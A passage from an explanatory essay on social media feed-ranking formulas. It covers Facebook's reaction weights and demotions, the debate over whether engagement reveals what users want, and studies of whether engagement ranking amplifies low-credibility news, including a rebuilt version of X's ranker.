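These figures measure how much predicted engagement the platform gives up for accuracy. By putting A first, the platform gives up 0.06 points of score, equivalent to a 12-point fall in the probability of a like, to show the user a post that is much more likely to be true. People can reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A formula with no accuracy term sets w_T to zero, so it never gives up predicted engagement for accuracy.

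An engineer might object that the weight on q is zero because good estimates of q are scarce, not because the company places little value on truth. This objection is reasonable for most posts, since heavily weighting an estimate that is little better than a guess would only add noise to the ranking. It is weaker where some evidence exists, such as a publisher's long record of false stories. In those cases the company has to decide how far to rely on imperfect estimates and whether to pay for better ones.

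A truth term also needs a rule for posts that make no factual claim. Giving a friend's wedding photograph a q of zero would put it at a disadvantage to every news story. Subtracting w_T times the probability that a post makes a false claim avoids this, because the photograph loses nothing. If posts A and B both make claims, their probabilities of falsehood are 0.1 and 0.8, so the gap between them is still 0.7 and the threshold is still 0.086. But this penalty gives a well-checked report no advantage over a joke, whereas a bonus for truth would. The choice between a penalty and a bonus depends on whether the feed is meant to inform people or only to avoid misleading them.

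### How Facebook set its weights

The fullest record of a company arguing about its own ranking weights comes from Facebook, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents. Merrill and Oremus (2021) used them to reconstruct part of the argument in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, for The Washington Post. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each of the five emoji reactions it had added to the like button (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes. Staff reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and so showed a stronger response. People had also been posting less, and the company tended to give high weights to features it wanted them to adopt. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

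In 2018 Facebook reorganised its ranking around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". The score was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that a user would like, react to, comment on or reshare a post, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Facebook said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay interprets the adjustment for closeness as a deliberate preference for friends, even if it somewhat reduced short-term engagement, because a model trained only on engagement would have learned without it whose posts each user tended to respond to.

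Facebook called certain types of action "meaningful". Resharing a post counted thirty times as much as liking it. Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as fifteen likes, and people who knew this used such comments to push posts up the feed. In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the high weight for comments. The essay suggests that this may have given a further advantage to divisive posts, which draw comments, but no later documents have come out to show whether it did.

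In the dispute over the angry reaction, the forecast is unusually easy to separate from the value judgment. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of each of its five reactions to that of four likes. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts containing political or health misinformation, low-quality news and abuse. Few people at the company seem to have doubted the finding, but they disagreed about what followed from it. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had once told users they could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although this would bring them more posts of the same kind.

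In July 2019 staff began to circulate a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. It required senior managers to accept "the principle of different values for different reaction types". At the last minute the company decided not to apply it worldwide, and an employee later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won. Equal weights, which may have looked neutral, meant that predicted anger raised a post exactly as much as predicted affection.

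Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to two. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists found that users began to see less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. If so, the weight Facebook had given to anger in those years had exposed users to more misinformation without making them more active. However, the newspaper did not say how large the reductions were, and Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the angry reaction alone.

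Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline made it sound as if Facebook had set out to reward anger, when the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions. That is a fair correction about the company's intentions, but it does not change how the formula weighted one reaction against another, or what Facebook's own researchers had told the company by 2019.

In another case from around the same time, a better-quality feed did reduce use of the app. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained models to predict their answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be "bad for the world", so the company wanted to rank such posts lower. The first model reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. Having measured this loss, managers adopted a weaker version, accepting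 more of the bad posts to keep some of the visits. The survey asked about a post's overall effect and not its truth, so the episode does not show how much use Facebook would lose by favouring accuracy.

Facebook's spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that the company keeps working to learn what gives people bad experiences "so we can reduce its distribution", and that this includes posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Lever said the purpose of meaningful social interactions was to encourage conversation between family and friends. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has a team to track them down and limit the damage.

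### Demotions outside the sum

That team usually relies on demotion, which lowers the score of a post that a separate system or a fact-checker has identified as false or otherwise harmful. Demotion means accuracy can affect the order of a feed even though the sum has no term for it. If a fact-checker rated post B false and the platform halved its score, B would fall from 0.14 to 0.07 and rank below A, which scores 0.08. Any cut of more than about 43 per cent would put B below A.

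A truth term slightly changes the score of every post that has an accuracy estimate, including doubtful ones, whereas a demotion removes a large part of a post's score only once someone is sure enough to call it false. Under demotion, accuracy therefore has zero weight in the ranking of posts that no one has checked. Because the cut is proportional, a popular falsehood loses more points than an obscure one but may keep enough to stay at the top.

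In 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion. A demotion that halved a score of a billion still left 500 million, so a post that the company had found harmful and demoted could still appear first. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The high weights in the main formula had undone the company's decision to demote harmful posts.

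It is hard to decide how large a demotion should be. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay simulates a post spreading through a network of users. When each user was 10 per cent less likely to see the post, the post still reached most of the network, but a 20 per cent reduction cut its reach tenfold. The figures depend on the simulated network, but they show why engineers who pick a demotion factor may not know how much exposure they are removing.

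Outsiders know much less about demotions than about weights, because the published code covers demotions least fully. In 2023 Twitter held back most of its software for detecting rule-breaking posts, along with its trained models and the data behind them. Messing found a "Do Not Amplify" setting in the code that seemed to appear nowhere in the company's public policies. X's August 2026 release is far larger. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. But according to *What's missing*, a guide to the repository, X left out the live ranking model's trained parameters, the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts, and some of its rule files. X also replaced several of the cut-offs for how severe a violation must be with the placeholder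 9.99. Outsiders can now work out how many likes X counts a reply as being worth, but not how likely its systems must rate a violation before they hide a post.

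## Whether engagement measures what users want

Defenders of engagement ranking can accept that someone has to choose the weights and still deny that the platform imposes its own values. In their view, the platform is only trying to find out what users want, which users show by what they click, reply to and share. Cunningham (2023) reports in the essay *Ranking by Engagement* that engineers at the platforms often argue this way and regard judging quality on users' behalf as "paternalistic".

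### The consumer-choice defence

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A platform should show people what they want to see and should not put its own judgment in place of theirs.
2. What people do when they are free to choose shows what they want.
3. Engagement is a record of what users freely do with posts.
4. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore shows people what they want.
5. Any other objective, such as accuracy, would give people less of what they want for the sake of a value that the platform has picked.
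6. So platforms should rank by predicted engagement.

Economists call the idea in premise 2 revealed preference. They have usually trusted it more than stated preference, which is what people say they want, because stating a preference requires no sacrifice and often fails to predict behaviour.

Premise 1 is a value judgment, so the argument cannot show that engagement ranking is free of values. At most, it shows that respect for users' choices is the only value involved. Even this is doubtful, because users' behaviour does not determine how much a reply should count relative to a like, and the argument leaves out harm to other people. But if premises 2 and 3 were true, engagement ranking would at least serve the person reading the feed, which would be a strong reason for using it.

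### Evidence from return visits

The best evidence that engagement ranking gives users what they want is that people with ranked feeds continue to use the platforms more over the long run. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. According to Cunningham, long-run daily use is typically 1 to 9 per cent higher among users with engagement-ranked feeds, and time spent is higher by a double-digit percentage. Twitter began keeping 1 per cent of its users on a mostly chronological feed in 2016. By 2022 those users were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than others, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In 2020, switching people to a semi-chronological feed for three months cut the time they spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent.

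If a feed merely tricks people into clicking, they should use it less as they learn to distrust it. Something like this happened when Facebook removed some of its quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. The rules that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. In both cases the early change in engagement was the opposite of the later one, so whether people keep coming back over the long run is better evidence of what they want than whether they click.

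Many people in the industry say companies understand that engagement alone isn't enough. A group with two decades' experience of working in and studying large platforms argues in Lawfare that companies must consider more than engagement if they want their platforms to last. Cunningham says managers would give up a good deal of engagement for more return visits.

The retention figures are a limited defence of engagement. Part of the gain may come from the quality rules in the ranked feeds. The range for daily use comes from Cunningham's own summary and is not in the published results of the Facebook experiments. Ranking also seems to raise time spent by much more than daily use, so much of the extra time must come from longer or more frequent visits on the days people open the app. It is less clear that people want those.

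People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, so the fact that only between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users switched ranking off is weak evidence that the rest wanted it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35 per cent kept them hidden when Meta turned it on for them. The default made such a large difference that users' settings revealed little about what most of them wanted.

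### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute premise 2. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the guest might welcome a refill. The host means well, and Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They show that the platform can still make users worse off if it treats behaviour as a record of preference.

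Their model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to see only a limited amount. The impulsive self reacts to each post. If a post hooks the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. If it does not, the reflective self chooses whether to stay.

Four numbers describe a visit. While the reflective self is still interested, each post is worth v to it on average. Viewing a post means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability q, and the post hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content.

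The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and gains v − W from each. After that the user wants to leave but stays until a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Those posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. So, for a user who opens the app:

**Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

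Welfare here means the reflective self's total gain from the visit. Suppose a user starts with v = 2, W = 1, q = 1/2 and p = 0, and the platform then tries three different changes to the feed:

| Feed | p | q | v | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harder to stop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop, with better posts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

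All three changes lengthen the visit from two posts to three. The first halves the user's welfare, while each of the others raises it by half. A platform that records only how much people view cannot tell these changes apart. The last row also shows that moreishness doesn't have to make anyone worse off, since posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable.

If the platform kept making the feed harder to stop and changed nothing else, the average visit would grow to four posts at p = 2/3, where the user's welfare is zero. Beyond that point the user would be better off staying away and would quit. A company tracking the length of visits would see them get steadily longer until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who, after years of heavy use, announce that they are deleting their accounts.

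Engagement can also mislead when nobody is hooked. A long series of instructional videos holds viewers longer than one short video that solves their problem, but gives them less value per minute. However, if no posts are very moreish and all are worth about the same, the model predicts that maximising engagement will leave users with close to the best feed available. In the model, therefore, whether engagement is a good guide depends on the content.

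The model also partly supports the retention argument. A person opens the original feed whenever W, the value of their other activities, is below 2. If the feed is harder to stop, the welfare formula becomes 2(2 − W) − W, which is positive only when W is below 4/3. A change that only made the feed harder to leave would therefore lose users whose W is between 4/3 and 2. But ranked feeds gain users compared with chronological ones, which suggests that they offer something the reflective self values.

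That inference assumes that the reflective self decides when to open the app. But many people pick up their phones out of habit or in response to a notification, and the model leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much a person needs later. Retention is also a weak test of welfare, because a user with W = 1 would keep returning to the feed that is harder to stop even though it provides half the welfare of the original feed.

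*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment in which some people got recommendations that matched what they actually wanted to choose, and others got recommendations that matched what they ideally wanted to choose. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and said they would be more willing to pay for that service and more likely to use it again. If people act on those intentions, a platform that optimises for immediate choice may lose some loyalty, although what people say they will do is weaker evidence than what they do.

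### What Twitter users said about their posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also obtained the ten newest posts from accounts that the person followed. Participants rated all of these posts in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

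Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that might be because people chose to follow angry accounts. Comparing against the chronological feed accounts for whom people follow. Asking users about each post gives further evidence of what they want, because people may follow an account without wanting to see everything it posts.

Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed. Posts in the engagement-ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked post would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 SD higher. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the engagement-ranked posts,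 people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the posts in place of the participants, they found a similar pattern.

Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious with the engagement-ranked posts than with the chronological ones, but also happier. Overall, they wanted the engagement-ranked posts slightly more, by 0.06 SD, but for political posts they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the service. That behaviour roughly matched what readers said they wanted from the feed as a whole, but not what they said about political posts, so the audit undermines the consumer-choice defence much more for political posts than for the rest.

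Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preference would have looked like. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These posts expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked ones, mainly because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but the share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-ranked feed.

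A preference for agreeable politics therefore seems partly deliberate. In an earlier Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss, engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. On Twitter, the pattern was reversed for politics. The small pool of posts may explain some of this, because half had been selected for predicted engagement, and civil posts from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about twenty posts one by one is unlike ordinary scrolling.

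### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, chosen to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model that the researchers trained on human judgments identified which of these values each post expressed. The researchers compared the posts available from accounts participants followed with the posts X chose for their For You feeds.

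They measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's order of values matches the order in which the posts favour them, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow had an average alignment of 0.30 with their values, with no difference between the parties. The values that X amplified had an average alignment of −0.15, meaning that X was more likely to promote the posts that suited users' values less.

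The researchers then looked at what participants did with posts over the next 24 hours:

| Alignment with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. This pattern was much weaker for replies, and Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they object to, and that X learns to show them more such posts because it has weighted replies heavily. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the Stanford institute that partly funded the work, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage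 with content they disagree with. The figures support that only for Democrats' replies.

The study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. Replies made up just 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people. The main finding is firmer, because a second study again found negative alignment for Democrats (−0.199), though it found slightly positive alignment for Republicans (0.037). The analysis also appears to estimate how much X amplifies each value across all users, not for each user separately. If so, it shows that X tends to promote posts about conformity, security and tradition over posts about caring, and that this order suits Democrats badly. It would not show that X finds the particular posts each person objects to.

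People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values tolerance might deliberately follow news about an intolerant politician and reply in the hope of changing minds. That reply reflects a sincere preference, but it would count as a failure under the measure of alignment.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier said predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. In July 2026 X introduced its extra reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost" and said it cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. He gave no data, but if he is right, X showed its users far less ragebait by changing how it interpreted their replies.

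### Hiding toxic posts

In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which Cunningham describes, participants installed browser software that hid the most toxic 7 per cent of posts on Facebook. They viewed an estimated 20 per cent fewer posts. Of every 100 posts they would otherwise have seen, the software hid 7, and they missed another 13 because they browsed less.

Cunningham finds the estimate hard to believe because the effect is extraordinarily large for so few posts, the results over time look weak, and more people may have dropped out of one group than the other, which would distort the comparison. Milli and colleagues cite a different experiment, on Twitter, in which moving posts hostile to political opponents lower in the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Twitter users may have had other posts to like instead, and the two experiments measured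 different things. It therefore remains uncertain how much a platform loses by hiding hostile posts.

Even if the 20 per cent figure is right, it does not show whether the participants lost anything they wanted. In the model of the two selves, hiding toxic posts might turn the feed that is harder to stop back into the original one. The user would then view two posts instead of three, and welfare would rise from 1 to 2. But if toxic posts keep the reflective self interested, hiding them would turn the feed that is interesting for longer back into the original, and the same drop in viewing would lower welfare from 3 to 2. To find out which had happened, researchers would need to ask participants how they felt about the time they spent, or see whether they chose to keep the software.

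Experience inside the companies partly supports the defence. Removing clickbait usually brings more people back in the long run, but reducing "sensitive" posts, which include nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship, often brings fewer back, Cunningham reports. Cunningham also reports that users often have fairly favourable opinions of such posts. If so, at least some of what critics call exploitation meets a demand that users would acknowledge if asked. The political posts in the Twitter audit are an exception, perhaps because of the type of post or the question researchers asked.

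### Whether stated preferences are any better

Survey answers can also mislead. People may ask for serious articles because they would like to be people who read them, and then ignore them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at several platforms found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. On five-point scales, almost everyone gives a 4 or a 5. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

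Platforms choose the wording of the questions, and Cunningham reports that they often try several versions and keep the one whose answers best match their own measures of quality. This lets a platform present its own judgment as its users' opinion, which is close to the paternalism that the consumer-choice defence was meant to avoid and is harder for users to notice.

Because survey answers are scarce, a platform also has to predict most of them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model, trained on survey responses, that estimates the probability that a viewer is satisfied with a video. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, which may reproduce some of the biases the survey was meant to correct. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's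 actual answers, which means they account for about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. Predictions this noisy can be a worse guide to what users want than a precise measure of something closely related.

Neither measure is always reliable, but some evidence would justify preferring one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a visit how satisfied they are and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit, the platform can rely more on engagement. If it rises at first and then falls, people are probably staying longer than they want to. The platform needs only a modest number of answers, because it uses them to decide how far to trust its behavioural data, not to rank individual posts.

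Long-run behaviour is a second check on what users want, because people who decide a service is not worth using can leave. A survey question that predicts who will still be using the service in a year is more likely to measure real wants than one that does not. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, though other models did not, and there is no clear public evidence. The effort an action takes is a less reliable sign of what users want. Workshop participants thought high-effort actions, such as writing a longer comment, were generally more valuable for retention, but a reply takes more effort than a like and fits people's values less well.

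These checks cannot show which self should count when the two disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, and say that they are adopting that perspective. In the experiment on ideal preferences, people got more enjoyment from what they actually wanted but thought better of what they ideally wanted. Someone could reasonably hold that enjoyment is enough to justify an hour of silly videos. Choosing between enjoyment and considered approval is a value judgment, and a platform makes it whenever it decides how much weight to give predicted survey answers. A platform can avoid some of this judgment by letting users decide, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) does by ranking feeds according to the values users declare, though Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers.

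Behaviour is most reliable as evidence of what users want when they can judge a post as they view it. A laugh is good evidence that a joke is funny, but readers usually cannot see whether a factual claim is true. Cunningham compares this to selling apples only by their looks, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples with little taste. Surveys have the same weakness, and in Cunningham's experience people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Someone who wants to learn the truth about a vaccine may share a false report, rate it highly and return the next day for more, and the platform cannot tell from their clicks or survey answers that the feed misinformed them.

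## Whether engagement ranking lowers the accuracy of what people see

Whether inaccurate posts draw more engagement than accurate ones is a separate question from whether engagement ranking shows people more of them than another rule would. A platform that ranks by engagement but also demotes accounts known for posting falsehoods may show fewer false posts than a chronological feed does, even if false posts draw more engagement. False posts could also draw less engagement on average and still be shown more under engagement ranking, because feeds mostly show the highest-scoring posts and a few false ones may score very high.

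### Engagement with false and low-quality news

The best-known evidence that falsehood draws more engagement is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They compared true and false stories that fact-checkers had examined, and concluded that the false ones spread farther on Twitter. Researchers usually attribute this to the novelty of false stories and the strong emotions they provoke. The data ran from 2006 to 2017, but Twitter switched to engagement-based ranking only in 2016, so ranking can explain only part of the difference.

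Later work has narrowed the claim. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) points out that fact-checkers choose true stories that seem important or controversial, so those stories do not represent true news in general. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) found that misinformation on Facebook during the 2020 election spread more slowly than other political content and depended on a small group of users. The paper attributes this partly to who shared the misinformation and how, and partly to periods of aggressive moderation before the election.

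Mosleh and colleagues avoided the problem of unusual true stories by collecting every news link they could find. Their data cover nearly 11 million posts, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They gave each link its publisher's quality rating, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They counted likes and reshares as engagement.

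Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, because people who share unreliable news may have more followers or write catchier posts than people who share reliable news. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement than that user's links to higher-quality ones. With the platforms combined, links to the worst sites drew about 7 per cent more engagement than links to the best.

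That is the difference between 100 and 107 likes and reshares. It could decide the order of two otherwise similar posts, but it is small next to the usual differences between posts. In the sample from X that Li and Gao used, the median post drew no replies, reposts or quotes, while posts in the top 1 per cent drew at least 206 likes. The gap also seems to come more from weak results for popular high-quality outlets, such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, than from unusual success by the worst sites. High-quality news was much more common and drew far more engagement in total.

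The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so an engagement formula cannot be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may simply prefer news that is novel, negative or moralising. Engagement ranking may still contribute. If people respond slightly more to worse news even without an algorithm, a system that predicts their responses well will learn this tendency and rank posts accordingly.

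The researchers could count views only on X. Low-quality links drew more views there, but the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. X may have limited the distribution of these links, or the people who repost them may have few followers.

This observational study controlled for the user but not the story. The same person may link to an unreliable site for a sensational story and to a newspaper for a dull one. The data also exclude Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where far more people get their news than on Gab or GETTR.

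*The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) gives some contrary evidence. In this experiment, 203 adults saw mock posts that varied in truth and style. They reported less interest in engaging with false posts than with true ones, but were no less likely to say they would share the false ones. They also rated how true each post seemed, which may have made them think about accuracy more than they would while scrolling.

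### Sharing without thinking about truth

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share false posts because they aren't thinking about truth when they share. Most users tell researchers that accuracy matters more to them than other reasons for sharing, but a social media feed draws their attention elsewhere. If Pennycook and Rand are right, a reminder to think about accuracy should reduce the sharing of false posts without affecting other sharing, but should have little effect on people who believe the false claim. In a survey experiment with more than 34,000 people in 16 countries, such a reminder reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4 per cent.

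*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook, Rand and eight others, 2024) reports two trials with real users. In early 2023, Meta's researchers randomly divided 33 million American Facebook users into two groups. One group saw ordinary advertisements, while the other saw accuracy reminders in some of the same slots, about three per person over three weeks. Some reminders were images with tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others included a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative group of users or its own software had flagged it.

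The reminders had a small, brief effect. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, 2.6 per cent fewer shared any in the hour after the first reminder than would have without it. Sharing of other posts did not change significantly. The researchers found no effect on the 93.5 per cent of users who had shared no misinformation that week, and no detectable effect on anyone over the full three weeks.

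On Twitter, the academic members of the team bought advertisements that showed people about three reminders a day for at least eight days. They ran three trials with active users who had recently shared low-quality news, conspiracy theories or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest. The users targeted with reminders shared 3.7 per cent less low-quality content than the comparison group. Only about 60 per cent of them saw a reminder, and the researchers estimate that those who did shared 6.3 per cent less. A fourth trial, with 81,290 people who had not recently shared low-quality news, found no significant effect.

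These results suggest that some shares are careless, and a ranking system that treats every share as a sign of value counts these too. The trials do not show how common careless sharing is. The effects may be small because people can easily scroll past an advertisement, in which case a more prominent reminder might do more, or because most false posts come from people who believe them. Lin and Pennycook argue that small reductions could add up, because each prevented share also removes a signal that would have helped the post rank higher, but neither trial measured this.

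That last argument depends on ranking and engagement reinforcing each other, and there is experimental evidence that they do. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 Americans to choose one article from each of four lists of ten. They shuffled the articles and randomly assigned the numbers of likes and shares displayed. Articles at the top of a list drew 17.8 per cent of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8 per cent. Articles with the highest like counts drew 21 per cent and those with the lowest 7.2 per cent. A post with an early lead can therefore attract more engagement because of its position and visible popularity. This applies to true posts as much as false ones, but it could enlarge a slight advantage for unreliable news.

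### A rebuilt version of X's ranker

To isolate the effect of the formula that combines a ranker's predictions, Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker that Twitter published in 2023 and changed only that formula. They trained it on posts from a collection of 40 million posts about the American election, dating from May to November 2024. Their version predicts likes, reposts, replies and quotes. A simulation then gives each post exposure according to its score and generates the responses it would receive. They judged a post's credibility by the sites it linked to, which allowed them to label only about 2.2 per cent of posts.

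Low-credibility posts did not get more engagement overall than high-credibility posts. Among the labelled original posts that Li and Gao set aside for testing, they averaged only about a third as many views. Li and Gao's argument depends on a difference in the kind of engagement. Among posts with the same total engagement, low-credibility posts averaged 3.7 reposts and 1.6 replies, while high-credibility posts averaged 3.2 reposts and 2.1 replies. Likes were about equal.

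Li and Gao treat likes and reposts as fast reactions that take one click, and replies and quotes as slow responses that require reading and writing. They argue that a weighted sum lets fast reactions substitute for slow responses, which gives low-credibility posts exposure they would lose if the formula required some slow engagement.

Their remedy is a threshold that reduces the score of any post with too little predicted slow engagement:

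**S′ = S · σ((S_slow − θ) / c)**

Here S is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The threshold is θ, and c sets how gradually the penalty takes effect. The function σ converts any number into a multiplier between 0 and 1 and equals one half when S_slow is at the threshold.

Posts C and D are invented examples, scored with the 2023 weights. Post C has a 4 per cent chance of a reply, 60 per cent of a repost and 50 per cent of a like. For post D, the chances are 10, 2 and 4 per cent. Both score 1.39 under the weighted sum, but replies contribute 0.54 to C's score and 1.35 to D's. With θ = 1 and c = 0.5, C's score falls to 0.40 and D's only to 0.93, so D now ranks above C.

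In the simulation, a threshold of 1 cut low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by 5.0 per cent, and a threshold of 2 cut it by 8.1 per cent. High-credibility posts gained exposure, and Li and Gao found no loss of engagement. But the threshold mainly reordered posts in the middle of the ranking, and the top tenth contained the same posts as before. Because people mostly read the top of a feed, the effect on what they see could be smaller than these figures.

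Changing the weights worked much less well than the threshold. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them moved exposure towards low-credibility posts. None achieved 80 per cent of the threshold's effect, and the best one counted only quotes, which would amount to a different product. X's August 2026 weights made no statistically detectable difference.

Even counting only replies and quotes achieved less than 7 per cent of the threshold's effect, probably because replies already made up most of the score. The low-credibility posts in the matched comparison had an average predicted chance of a reply of 0.238. At a weight of 13.5, that adds 3.2 points to an average score of about 3.9. Removing likes and reposts therefore lowers such a post's score only slightly, whereas the threshold can shrink the whole score.

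Facebook's data scientists saw misinformation drop after the company stopped counting angry reactions, which appears to conflict with this result. But angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, and none of the four actions in Li and Gao's model is as closely tied to misinformation.

The phrase "propagates faster" in the study's title could give the wrong impression about misinformation, since low-credibility posts got less exposure than others. Li and Gao show that these posts do better under the weighted sum than they would under the threshold. They did not compare the weighted sum with a chronological feed. Corsi looked for amplification on Twitter itself in a 2024 observational study, which Li and Gao cite among audits that found the platform amplified low-credibility and political content.

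The rebuilt ranker is also much simpler than Twitter's, which used several thousand features. It uses 18, covering the author, the post and the time. None of them describes the person looking at the feed, so the model cannot show whether ranking directs false posts to the people most likely to respond to them. Li and Gao varied the design in 46 ways and got the same pattern each time, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the set-up, but this does not replace a test on real users.

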